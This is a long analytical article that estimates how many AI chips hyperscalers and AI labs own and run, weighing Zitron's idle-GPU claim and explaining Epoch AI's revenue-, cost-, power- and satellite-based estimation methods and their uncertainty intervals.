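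SemiAnalysis had criticized similar claims before Zitron's September article came out. When reports said that half of the US data centers due in 2026 were late, it blamed forecasts that "take announcements at face value". A company may announce a site it never had the money or power to build, and the site will then look delayed even though nobody bought chips for it. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of the data center industry, so it has an interest in criticizing rival forecasts. But its objection seems right, and it weakens the inference that chips are in storage because data centers haven't been built.

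Zitron next argues that Microsoft misled the public about the scale of its AI buildout. The company had said it was adding about a gigawatt of capacity a quarter, but Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that only about 2 of its roughly 12 gigawatts were centered on AI chips. Zitron had already reached nearly the same figure for AI capacity from a leaked count of Microsoft's GPUs.

Readers who took "capacity" to mean AI capacity got the wrong impression. Still, the other 10 gigawatts could be running ordinary servers, which Microsoft also needs. An infrastructure expert at the company told Bloomberg that newer AI tools use more of these servers. The small AI share therefore doesn't show that GPUs are idle. To show that, Zitron would need to subtract the number of GPUs in operation from the number Microsoft had bought.

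Zitron also relies on Nadella's remark for the premise that chips wait a long time after delivery. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), published a month after his article, provides better evidence. It describes internal Amazon emails that Business Insider had seen. AWS used to take ownership of racks only when they arrived finished at a data center. Under a process called Early Rack Receipt, it now takes ownership sooner and stores some racks in warehouses because the intended sites lack power. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks this way in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more each month after that. One Amazon team complained that there was no clear forecast for installing them all.

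Amazon did not deny that it stores racks. A spokesperson called it "best business practice", and the company expects large returns from securing hardware early. At $3 million a rack, the August deliveries alone would be about 120,000 GPUs. Even if AWS had stored every rack it expected from August through November, the total would be about $14 billion, which is a lot of idle hardware for one company but 7% of Zitron's figure.

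The last premise is about company accounts. Zitron points to $374 billion of "construction in progress", an account where a company records the cost of an asset until it is ready for use and depreciation begins. The account can certainly contain chips. iTiger's *For Investors, "Data Center Construction Costs" Are a "Financial Black Box"* notes that companies often buy GPUs while a building is still going up. According to the financial commentator kakashiii111, Meta used to disclose that the account included servers and network equipment held by its suppliers, but stopped doing so in its annual report for 2024.

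The accounts don't show what share consists of chips. At the end of 2024, Alphabet reported $50.6 billion of assets not yet in service, Amazon $46.4 billion and Meta $26.8 billion, while Microsoft gave no comparable figure. An article in the National Law Review calls the disclosure of these balances insufficient and inconsistent. GPUs would have to make up at least 53% of the $374 billion total to exceed $200 billion.

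That share seems plausible. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. *Financing the data center boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, puts the cost per megawatt at $8 million to $14 million for the shell alone and $21 million to $31 million with GPUs and servers, so the hardware is roughly 55 to 62% of the total.

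Those shares describe finished sites, but construction in progress consists of unfinished ones. In *Stop talking just about GPUs*, Gamble quotes an industry source who says computing hardware is one of the last things to go into a data center. A half-built site may therefore have cost billions of dollars and contain no GPUs.

How long each cost stays in the account also matters. Suppose two-thirds of a company's spending goes on equipment that stays there for three months, and one-third on building work that stays for nine months on average. At a steady rate of spending, equipment would make up 40% of the balance, or $150 billion of Zitron's $374 billion. If the company bought equipment earlier, so that it stayed in the account for six months, the share would rise to 57%, or about $214 billion. Outsiders don't know either period, so the same balance could fit Zitron's figure or a much lower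 one.

Leasing may favour Zitron's reading, because where a landlord pays for the building, the tenant's construction in progress may be mostly equipment. Fortune (2026), citing an analysis by Moody's, reported that by the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers had signed $662 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun and did not appear on their balance sheets. However, the "equipment" in all these calculations includes network hardware and ordinary servers, and Amazon's construction in progress presumably also includes retail warehouses.

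A chip in this account doesn't have to be in a warehouse; it might be in a rack on site while engineers test it. Ordinary installation times could explain a large total without any hoarding. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the capital spending of the five hyperscalers should exceed $800 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that went on equipment, they would buy about $133 billion of equipment each quarter, and a delay of four and a half months between purchase and use would leave $200 billion of it waiting at any time. If equipment were only half of the spending, the delay would need to be six months to leave the same amount waiting.

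The same arithmetic makes it hard to reconcile Zitron's total with his claim that installation takes years. The hyperscalers spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and are spending about twice that in 2026, so a year's worth of equipment would cost roughly $270 billion to $530 billion. An average delay of two years would leave far more than $200 billion of equipment unused, so his total fits delays of months better.

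No one seems to have answered the $200 billion figure directly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, which somewhat supports the idea that buyers had ordered too much. But an unsold server is different from one that a hyperscaler has bought and can't power, and it would not be in the hyperscaler's accounts.

Zitron is probably right that much of the delivered hardware isn't running, and Amazon's emails show that some of it is in warehouses. But his total is an estimate based on an accounting category that combines stored chips with unfinished construction. Someone using a table based on sales would do better to assume that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold than to subtract $200 billion of GPUs.

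### Telling the four kinds of figure apart

Figures also differ in how they are known. Each is projected, verified, disclosed or estimated. These categories can seem to overlap, so it helps to test for them in that order. A figure is projected if it is for a date later than its publication, whoever stated it. Otherwise, it is verified if someone has independently checked it. An unchecked figure is disclosed if the company has publicly stated it for chips that the company owns or uses, and estimated if someone worked it out from other evidence.

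"Independent" has to exclude anyone who owns, sells, rents or finances the chips, and should also exclude anyone who only repeats the company's number. A figure that fits none of the four categories has no known basis and is of little use to readers.

A chief executive's figure usually counts as disclosed, even if it is round and comes from a stage or a social media post. On September 25, 2026, Elon Musk posted that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center consisted of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. In the same post, he gave targets of 220,000 more GPUs for the following week and another 220,000 for November. The 550,000 GPUs are a disclosed figure, while the targets are only projected. State of AI Report keeps the two separate and does not treat a passed target date as proof that the chips are running. Including the targets would bring the total to 990,000 GPUs, 440,000 more than Musk said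 the data center had.

OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for its data center capacity at the end of 2025 may have been the company's own estimate rather than a final reading. OpenAI's chart, which Epoch AI reproduces, labels the last bar "2025E". In financial charts, an E normally stands for "estimated" or "expected", but few people who quote the figure mention the E. If OpenAI published the chart before the year ended, the figure was a projection at that point.

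A figure in a securities filing deserves more trust than one in a post, because lawyers review filings before publication and investors can sue over false statements in them. It is still a disclosed figure, produced by the company's own staff. Auditors examine the financial statements and may check that expensive equipment exists, but their opinion doesn't cover the number of GPUs in the description of the business.

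Filings are often most useful for showing whether chips are in operation. Nscale's prospectus lists its Portuguese site as "Active" and defines the word as online and generating revenue, which is clearer than anything Oracle said about Abilene. In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX stated that it had brought 220,000 GPUs online at Colossus 2. Three months later, Musk posted a figure two and a half times as high. The site may well have grown that fast, but his post is the only source for the larger figure.

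Leaked internal documents are harder to classify. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, but this was a competitor's estimate. The emails about Amazon's racks, by contrast, describe Amazon's own purchases, and their writers presumably had access to its records.

A leaked count of a company's own chips doesn't count as disclosed, because the company hasn't stated it publicly or accepted responsibility for it. The journalist who publishes it has to judge whether the document is genuine and whether it covers the whole company, so the count is an estimate until the company confirms it. It may be a very good estimate, and more accurate than some disclosed figures. The four kinds describe how a number became known, which is only a rough guide to its accuracy.

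Satellite-based chip counts are estimates, though people easily mistake them for verified figures because they come from outside the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as a layer of "independent verification". That term is fair for buildings and cooling equipment, but not for the chips inside. Epoch AI accurately calls the figures in its satellite-based database "independent estimates".

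Estimates often combine outside evidence with disclosures. At an earlier stage of Colossus 2, a finished battery installation and connected gas turbines suggested that the first part of the site was running, but the figure of 110,000 GPUs in it came only from Musk.

A tenant's statement can make a chip count more believable without verifying it. When Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, it announced that the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, close to the 230,000 that State of AI Report lists for the site from other sources. Anthropic was paying for the chips and had every reason to find out how many there were, but it is a party to the deal and may have repeated its landlord's number.

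### How close public supercomputers come to verification

Public supercomputers probably have the best-documented chip counts. JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, has 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips in its main section. EuroHPC, the European public body that supports the machine, publishes the count. JUPITER also appears in the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard calculation.

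The benchmark adds something that a press release can't. No chip can run faster than its peak speed, so a measured speed sets a minimum for the number of chips at work:

minimum number of chips = measured speed ÷ peak speed of one chip

If a machine with a claimed 20,000 chips reached 60% of their combined peak performance on a benchmark, at least 12,000 of them must have been running. The other 8,000 could be missing, since a complete machine running at 60% efficiency would produce the same result. A benchmark can therefore rule out large exaggerations but not smaller ones. The operators also run the test and submit the result themselves.

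On a strict reading, JUPITER's count is therefore disclosed, with unusually good support. EuroHPC, as a public funder, could reasonably count as a checker of the hardware Nvidia sold to the project, because it is independent enough of the suppliers and has to make sure it received what it paid for. But it is hardly independent of the project itself.

Private companies sometimes provide the same kind of evidence for a small part of their fleets. Microsoft has a Top500 entry for Eagle, a machine with 14,400 H100s, and CoreWeave used 8,192 GB300s in a run of the MLPerf training benchmark. Neither result is much help in estimating the size of the company's whole fleet.

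Most figures that people call verified are weaker than these. A researcher who traces "131,000 GPUs" back to Oracle's call has verified only that Oracle said it, because nobody outside the company has counted the GPUs. State of AI Report relies mainly on operators' announcements, company filings, Nvidia's press releases, trade publications and analysts' estimates. Even its "exact (published)" label for national supercomputer counts means only that the owner gave a precise number. Checking a quotation is worthwhile because many numbers turn out to have no original source, but it doesn't show that a disclosed figure is correct.

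The table below combines the two questions, with one figure per cell where a suitable one exists. The rows show the state of the chips at the time the figure describes, or "announced" if they are only planned.

| State | Verified | Disclosed | Estimated | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | – | – | – | 2 million more Nvidia GPUs for AWS in 2027 and 2028 |
| Ordered | – | More than 50,000 B300s for the cloud company IREN | – | – |
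| Delivered | – | 131,000 GPUs at Abilene, June to August 2026 | 20 million H100e worldwide, end of 2025 | 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips for Amazon in 2025 (Morgan Stanley, early 2025) |
| Installed | – | 1,328 H100s in an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, June 2026 | – | – |
| Running | JUPITER's 23,536 GH200s come closest | 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, September 2026 | 1.7 million H100e used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 220,000 more GB300s at Colossus 2 in November 2026 |

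Some of the gaps follow from the definitions, since announced chips are still plans and their number can only be projected. Others exist because outsiders can observe only some stages. Analysts can estimate deliveries from revenue and running chips from electric power, but neither helps much in counting chips that are installed but not yet working. The verified column is nearly empty because companies rarely let outsiders inspect their records or buildings. Its one entry is a publicly funded machine with about 24,000 chips, while the largest private fleets have millions.

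## How analysts estimate counts that companies do not publish

Companies that keep their chip counts secret still publish a good deal about their finances, electricity use and buildings, which analysts use to estimate the counts. They divide a seller's revenue by the price of a chip, or a buyer's spending by a price estimated from the chip's manufacturing cost. To estimate who owns the chips, they split a seller's total among its customers. They also build estimates up from individual data centers. Each method needs at least one number that outsiders know poorly.

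### Dividing revenue by price

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database estimates Nvidia chip counts from the company's quarterly revenue from computing hardware. The model splits each quarter's revenue among the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, then divides each chip's share by an average price.

A reader can do a rough version of this for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia's compute revenue that year was $102.3 billion. Perhaps 3% of that ($3 billion) came from software and cloud services, about 13% ($13 billion) from the H20, and $11 billion from the first Blackwell chips. That leaves about $75 billion for the other Hopper chips.

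Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips sold for an average of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. At those prices, $75 billion would buy 2.3 million to 3.0 million chips. The full model works quarter by quarter, and the sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 adds up to about 2.67 million chips for calendar year 2024.

The price is the weakest input. Nvidia negotiates with its customers in private, and reported prices often cover different hardware. In 2023 SemiAnalysis put the GPUs in an eight-GPU server at about $24,000 each, but the complete server at about $34,000 per GPU. In 2024 CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 without saying whether they included the server, while the Financial Times quoted $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. Dividing the same $75 billion by $20,000 gives 3.75 million Hoppers, while dividing it by $40,000 gives half as many.

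Epoch AI narrowed the range partly by using Jensen Huang's statement that the 4 million Hoppers sold outside China had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. This probably improved the estimate, but it also means comparing the model with Huang's count is not a fully independent test. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data records an example from January 2026, when Epoch AI found that its code had been using higher prices than intended, which made the chip count too low. Correcting the mistake produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed.

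How analysts divide revenue between chip generations affects their estimates of total computing capacity more than their estimates of chip counts. A billion dollars buys about 35,000 Hoppers at $28,200 each, or about 27,000 GB200s at $37,000. Those GB200s provide about 68,000 H100e, nearly twice the capacity of the Hoppers. An analyst who assigns a billion dollars to the wrong generation will be off by about 8,000 chips but 33,000 H100e. Nvidia's comments to investors limit this error. For example, the company said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of its data-center compute revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025.

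AMD's data-center revenue is harder to use because it combines AI chips with other products. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow the AI chip share to between 25% and 40% of $3.24 billion. The highest plausible AI chip revenue was therefore 1.6 times the lowest, and estimating a chip count from it also requires assuming a price.

### Dividing spending by a modelled cost

For Google's TPUs, analysts have to estimate both the spending and the price. Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom chips. If Google accounted for around 90% of the custom-chip revenue, it spent about $12 billion on TPUs.

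Google's share was easier to estimate for 2024. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Epoch AI subtracted this from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue and attributed the remaining $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. For 2025, it relied on analysts' estimates and on the roughly 75% growth in Google's capital spending.

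To find the price, Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make, including the silicon, the memory, the packaging and the power hardware. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price that is left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPUv7 costs perhaps $5,000 to make. Broadcom has only hinted at its margin on these chips. The chip would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60%, and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, which matches a report in The Information, but one research firm put it at $8,000.

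The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate is probably the mix of TPU versions. Google and the press say little about it, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. The table below shows what $12 billion would have bought if Google had spent all of it on one version. Each row is an extreme case, because Google bought a mixture.

| Version | Price | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
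|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.20 | 0.9 million |
| TPUv6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| TPUv7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

For a given budget, assuming that Google bought the $4,100 TPUv6e instead of the $12,000 TPUv7 almost triples the estimated number of chips but raises the H100e total by only about 17%. This is because the two chips cost Google similar amounts for the same peak speed, about $4,400 per H100e for the TPUv6e and $5,100 for the TPUv7. An analyst who is unsure how Google divided its spending between them can therefore still estimate its computing capacity fairly well.

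The older TPUv5e, by contrast, costs about $13,600 per H100e. Replacing it with the TPUv6e cuts the number of chips by a third but triples the capacity. In January 2026, feedback from experts led Epoch AI to assume that Google had moved to newer versions faster than it had previously assumed. The *Changelog* reports that the estimate of TPU capacity rose by 36%, while the estimated number of chips rose by only about 5%.

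Errors in estimating Google's share of Broadcom's revenue matter more in 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Tan said in September that shipments of TPUs for Google, TPUs for Anthropic, and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all growing. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in the next quarter, more than in its entire 2025 fiscal year. If custom chips still account for 65% of that, an error of ten percentage points in Google's share of custom-chip revenue is worth about $1.4 billion. At $12,000 a chip, this is nearly 120,000 TPUv7s, or about 270,000 H100e.

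### Dividing sales among owners

An estimate of Nvidia's total sales doesn't show who bought the chips. Nvidia's regulatory filings give its largest customers' shares of revenue but don't name the customers, many of which are server makers that pass the chips on. Its comments to investors are more useful. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

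For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said "hyperscalers" made up slightly more than half. That group had five members because it included Meta. The percentages look almost the same, but the big buyers' share had fallen, and an analyst who did not notice the change in wording would have missed the decline.

These disclosures cover only the group, so analysts need other evidence for each company. Bloomberg's analysts estimated, with data through January 2025, that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Alphabet for 5.6%. Omdia instead estimated the number of chips, at 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta in 2024. Epoch AI compared the two sets of estimates after scaling Omdia's numbers to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, because Omdia's total was much lower than Epoch AI's own. The scaled estimates seem to agree well with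 Bloomberg's, which supports the companies' relative sizes but not the total.

Analysts can use capital spending as a rough check on their estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI first estimated that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which seems unlikely because AI was driving the growth in that spending. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate to about 13%. Oracle's capital spending was only about half of Meta's, but Epoch AI estimated its share at 7 to 8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of the money on equipment.

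A company's share of revenue is also slightly smaller than its share of chips if it gets a discount. Suppose hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else. For each dollar, they get more chips than the average price implies by this factor:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, the factor is about 1.03 to 1.06. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the shares, which are the weakest input. The best evidence about buyers is the analysts' estimates, which mostly describe 2024. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much capacity in 2025, so most of the hardware shipped after the period those estimates cover. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so each percentage point of share represents about 130,000 H100e.

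Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google about 9% each for 2025. It acknowledges that the balance between them may have shifted, since both were installing more of their own chips. The group disclosures keep the sum roughly right, so if Amazon's share is two points too high, the other companies' shares are probably two points too low combined.

Analysts will soon have to divide counts of shipped TPUs between Google and other owners as well. Epoch AI credited all TPUs to Google until the end of 2025, but Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s to own directly. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026 if forecasts of total production are right.

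### Working from sites

Data centers offer a route that avoids prices, because a site's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. The calculation is:

number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per installed chip

The power per installed chip includes a share of the power used by its server and network. It is about 2,090 watts for a GB200 and 1,450 for an H100. A site with 100 megawatts for its computing equipment could therefore run about 48,000 GB200s, equivalent to 121,000 H100e, or about 69,000 H100s. Assuming GB200s instead of H100s raises the estimate by about 75%, so the chip type is usually the least reliable input for a single site with a known power supply.

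A figure in megawatts can also be ambiguous. If the 100 megawatts cover the whole facility, including cooling, and the facility uses 1.4 times as much power as its computers, only about 71 megawatts go to computing.

CoreWeave is an unusually good case because it has disclosed both its power and its chip counts. It ended 2023 with 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts, and 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts. The 197,000 new chips, nearly all H100s and H200s, used an average of 1,472 watts each, very close to what Epoch AI had calculated from server specifications. In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power, which reached 850 megawatts. Assuming that the company bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, Epoch AI estimated that it had about 497,000 GPUs running at the end of the year, or 781,000 H100e.

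When a company does not disclose how much power a data center uses, analysts can estimate it from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, and most modern AI data centers have their cooling equipment outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers describes how it identifies the cooling units in satellite images, counts and measures their fans, and estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, it estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the site implied.

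Other sites are less clear. In theory, the true cooling capacity could be double or half the model's figure, though Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled units at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which would make the work hard for other analysts to repeat.

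When Epoch AI doesn't know what type of chip a site uses, it infers the type from the owner and the date, using its own data on chip ownership. Some of that ownership data, including all of xAI's chips and part of Amazon's, comes from Epoch AI's site estimates. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the ownership entries that don't depend on those estimates. However, agreement between the ownership and site databases about xAI is not independent evidence, since both rely on the same site estimates.

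To estimate a company's total chip count from a few sites, an analyst needs to know what share of its chips those sites hold. Epoch AI estimated that two large Amazon data centers held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then estimated what share of Anthropic's Trainium2s were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used. Epoch AI called the second share, 60 to 90%, a "rough guess". The resulting total was 1.9 million chips, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI now prefers a lower figure that Amazon has disclosed.

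For a worldwide total, the weakest input is the share of sites that the analyst has found. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, checked this share for their list of about 500 large AI systems built since 2019, which they compiled from company announcements, supercomputer rankings, web searches and Epoch AI's data on AI models. They compared the number of chips in these systems with estimates of how many each company had made.

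One published list of AI computing systems covered only about 20 to 37% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had produced by the end of 2024. It included 830,000 of these chips in systems confirmed to be operating, while estimates of production ranged from 2.5 to 4.5 million. Those rounded numbers give 18 to 33%, slightly lower than the published range. Epoch AI's later sales table adds up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s for the period, which would put the coverage at 23%.

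The list covered other chips less well, including less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Nvidia and AMD publicize big installations to attract customers, while Google has little reason to describe chips that it does not sell. They estimate that the list covered 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity overall.

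Multiplying every count by about five would not correct for this, because the list's coverage varies by company. It had 43% of the H100s that Meta said it owned and none of those attributed to Apple or Amazon, so multiplying would make Meta's count far too high and leave the other two at zero. The Federal Reserve (2026) more safely treats Epoch AI's data on clusters in China as a lower bound. Entries in that database also vary in quality. When a cluster's power is public but its chips are not, its listed speed may be an estimate based on the typical efficiency of the likely chips. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide, such entries get a lower certainty rating.

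Satellite tracking has improved coverage of the largest sites. When Epoch AI launched its data-center database in November 2025, the 13 sites in it held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the capacity in operation. The 90% interval for that share is 30% to 79%, so a world total scaled up from these sites would be 2.6 times as high using the low end of the interval as using the high end.

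### Where a 90% interval comes from

Most of these estimates have several uncertain inputs, which Epoch AI usually combines with Monte Carlo simulation to work out how uncertain the final result is. The analyst chooses a range for each input and decides which values within it are more likely. A computer picks a random value for each input according to those likelihoods and calculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in the CoreWeave model). The middle result is the median, and removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results leaves the 90% interval.

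For OpenAI, the calculation starts from the 1.9 gigawatts the company disclosed for the end of 2025. The simulation varies that figure by up to 50 megawatts to allow for rounding. It uses a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the power for computing equipment and a 10% chance that it meant the whole facility. It also varies the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, because a longer delay means that more of OpenAI's chips were older Hoppers. A run with a short delay might end up near 2 million H100e, while a run in which the 1.9 gigawatts is facility power might end up near 1.3 million. The median across runs is 1.74 million, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

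Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity from its cloud spending and rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e for the same date. This is close to the power-based estimate, which is reassuring because spending and power data are mostly separate evidence. The two models agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

The simulation is only as reliable as the ranges that go into it, and many of those are judgments. Epoch AI describes its price range for the GB200 as a "somewhat unprincipled" widening of a narrower one, and calls its estimate of how Meta divides chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of the company "vibe-sy". A rough range is better than none, but the 90% interval expresses how confident the analyst is. Nobody has measured how often such intervals contain the true value, and doing so would require later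 disclosures.

Unrounded numbers can also make the results look more exact than they are. Epoch AI's table gives 791,332 Hoppers for the third quarter of 2024, with an interval from 675,899 to 930,021. Epoch AI says it often leaves these numbers unrounded to make sums slightly more accurate, and it warns readers not to treat them as precise.

A narrow interval may just mean that the analyst varied few inputs. For CoreWeave's running chips, the interval is only 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, or about 3% either way. The simulation varied Nvidia's sales, the delay before installation and the power used by Blackwell servers, but not the assumption that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied CoreWeave's power by the number of H100e per megawatt at the Abilene data center and got 734,000, which is close enough to support the estimate but below the interval.

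### Why some errors cancel

When an analyst adds several estimates together, the total is more uncertain if their errors are connected. Independent errors partly cancel, because some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, but a shared cause of error will make all the estimates wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures for Hoppers in 2024 show how much this matters. The 90% intervals extend roughly 90,000, 105,000, 127,000 and 108,000 chips on either side of their midpoints. For independent errors, the standard rule is to square these numbers, add the squares and take the square root. For errors that move together completely, the numbers simply add up:

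- Independent errors: √(90² + 105² + 127² + 108²) ≈ 217, or 217,000 chips
- Shared errors: 90 + 105 + 127 + 108 = 430, or 430,000 chips

The total for the year is 2.67 million, so it is uncertain by about 8% in the first case and 16% in the second. The uncertainty is probably closer to 16%, because Epoch AI uses a single price range for all of 2024, and that range alone allows for an error of about 12% either way. If the average price was higher than Epoch AI assumed, the count is likely too high in all four quarters.

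The interval for Google's total also depends on whether the errors in its parts are treated as independent. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips (interval 0.95 to 1.58 million) and 3.73 million H100e of TPUs (interval 3.07 to 4.55 million). Treating the errors as independent, it gets a total of 4.98 million, with an interval from 4.25 to 5.85 million. If both estimates were too low or too high together, the interval would be about a third wider, running from about 4.0 to 6.1 million.

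Epoch AI acknowledges that treating the errors as independent is a simplification. The estimates could all be too low if Google bought more AI hardware of every kind than outsiders realize. The errors could also run in opposite directions, because a company that buys more TPUs may need fewer Nvidia chips. In that case, the interval should be narrower.

Shared errors affect comparisons less than totals. If Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips are 10% too low, its counts of those chips are about 11% too high for both Microsoft and Meta, which does not change the ratio between the two companies. The error does make the world total wrong, along with any comparison between Microsoft's Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs. Tables from different publishers can also share errors if they use the same sources.

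### Errors that no interval includes

A simulation can account only for uncertainties that the analyst has thought of. Epoch AI noticed that OpenAI's gigawatt figures might refer to the whole facility and built that possibility into its model. It could not do the same for Tesla, which told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity but did not say how it had converted its chips. Epoch AI accepts Tesla's figure without adjustment. If Tesla mixed sparse and dense speeds, the count could be off by a factor of two, and simulating a range of prices or delays would not account for that error.

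Estimates can also leave out a buyer. Until April 30, 2026, Epoch AI's ownership data had no estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China, according to the data's *Changelog*. Its figure for Chinese customers covered only legal purchases, about 400,000 H100e, while the median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e. An interval around the legal purchases could have been sound and still have missed most of the Nvidia computing capacity in China. The world total was not affected, because Nvidia's sales already included the smuggled chips and the data had only attributed them to the wrong owners.

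Missing products make the total too low. The sales model omits Amazon's Trainium3, Microsoft's Maia, the "hundreds of thousands" of custom chips that Meta has disclosed, and several smaller designers' products. Epoch AI thinks the designers it does not cover together have less than 10% of the world's capacity. Its reasons include rough industry estimates and its belief that it would have heard more about any company as large as AMD.

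Some errors are mistakes in the data. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from the category for other owners. The *Changelog* puts the effect at around 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. More simulation runs would not have revealed the error, since every run would have counted the same chips twice.

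## What happened when estimates met disclosed figures

In the few cases where a company has published a chip count that outsiders had already estimated, the errors range from under 10% to almost 80%. The error for Microsoft may be larger still, but the count used for comparison came from leaked documents. Each ratio below is the estimate divided by the later figure, so a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

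### Nvidia's sales through October 2025

Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell packages, excluding China. Epoch AI's sales model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same period, about 8% higher for Hopper and 15% lower for Blackwell. The model has uncertainty intervals for single quarters, but Epoch AI did not state one for these totals.

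The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million in the model and 7 million in Huang's account. They cancel less in computing capacity because each Blackwell counts for more. If every Blackwell had the speed of a GB200, the model's total would be 10.7 million H100e, 7% below Huang's 11.6 million.

Rounding could explain the whole Hopper difference, since a true count of 4.3 million would round to 4 million. It does not explain the Blackwell difference, because the model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million rather than 6 million. Epoch AI adds that the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up.

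Huang's revenue figure for those 4 million Hoppers, $100 billion or $25,000 each, is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's Nvidia compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share and got a total of about $126 billion. At $25,000 a chip, that would be 5 million Hoppers, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000 it would be 4.2 million, which fits Huang's count but not his average price.

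Huang may have rounded the revenue heavily. Otherwise, about $26 billion of what Epoch AI attributed to Hopper came from something else. Some could be server parts, although those arguably belong in Huang's total too. Some could be sales of the L40, a weaker data-center GPU that the model leaves out, but the one forecast Epoch AI cites put L40 sales at only $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. Software's share might also be slightly higher than the 1 to 4% in the model.

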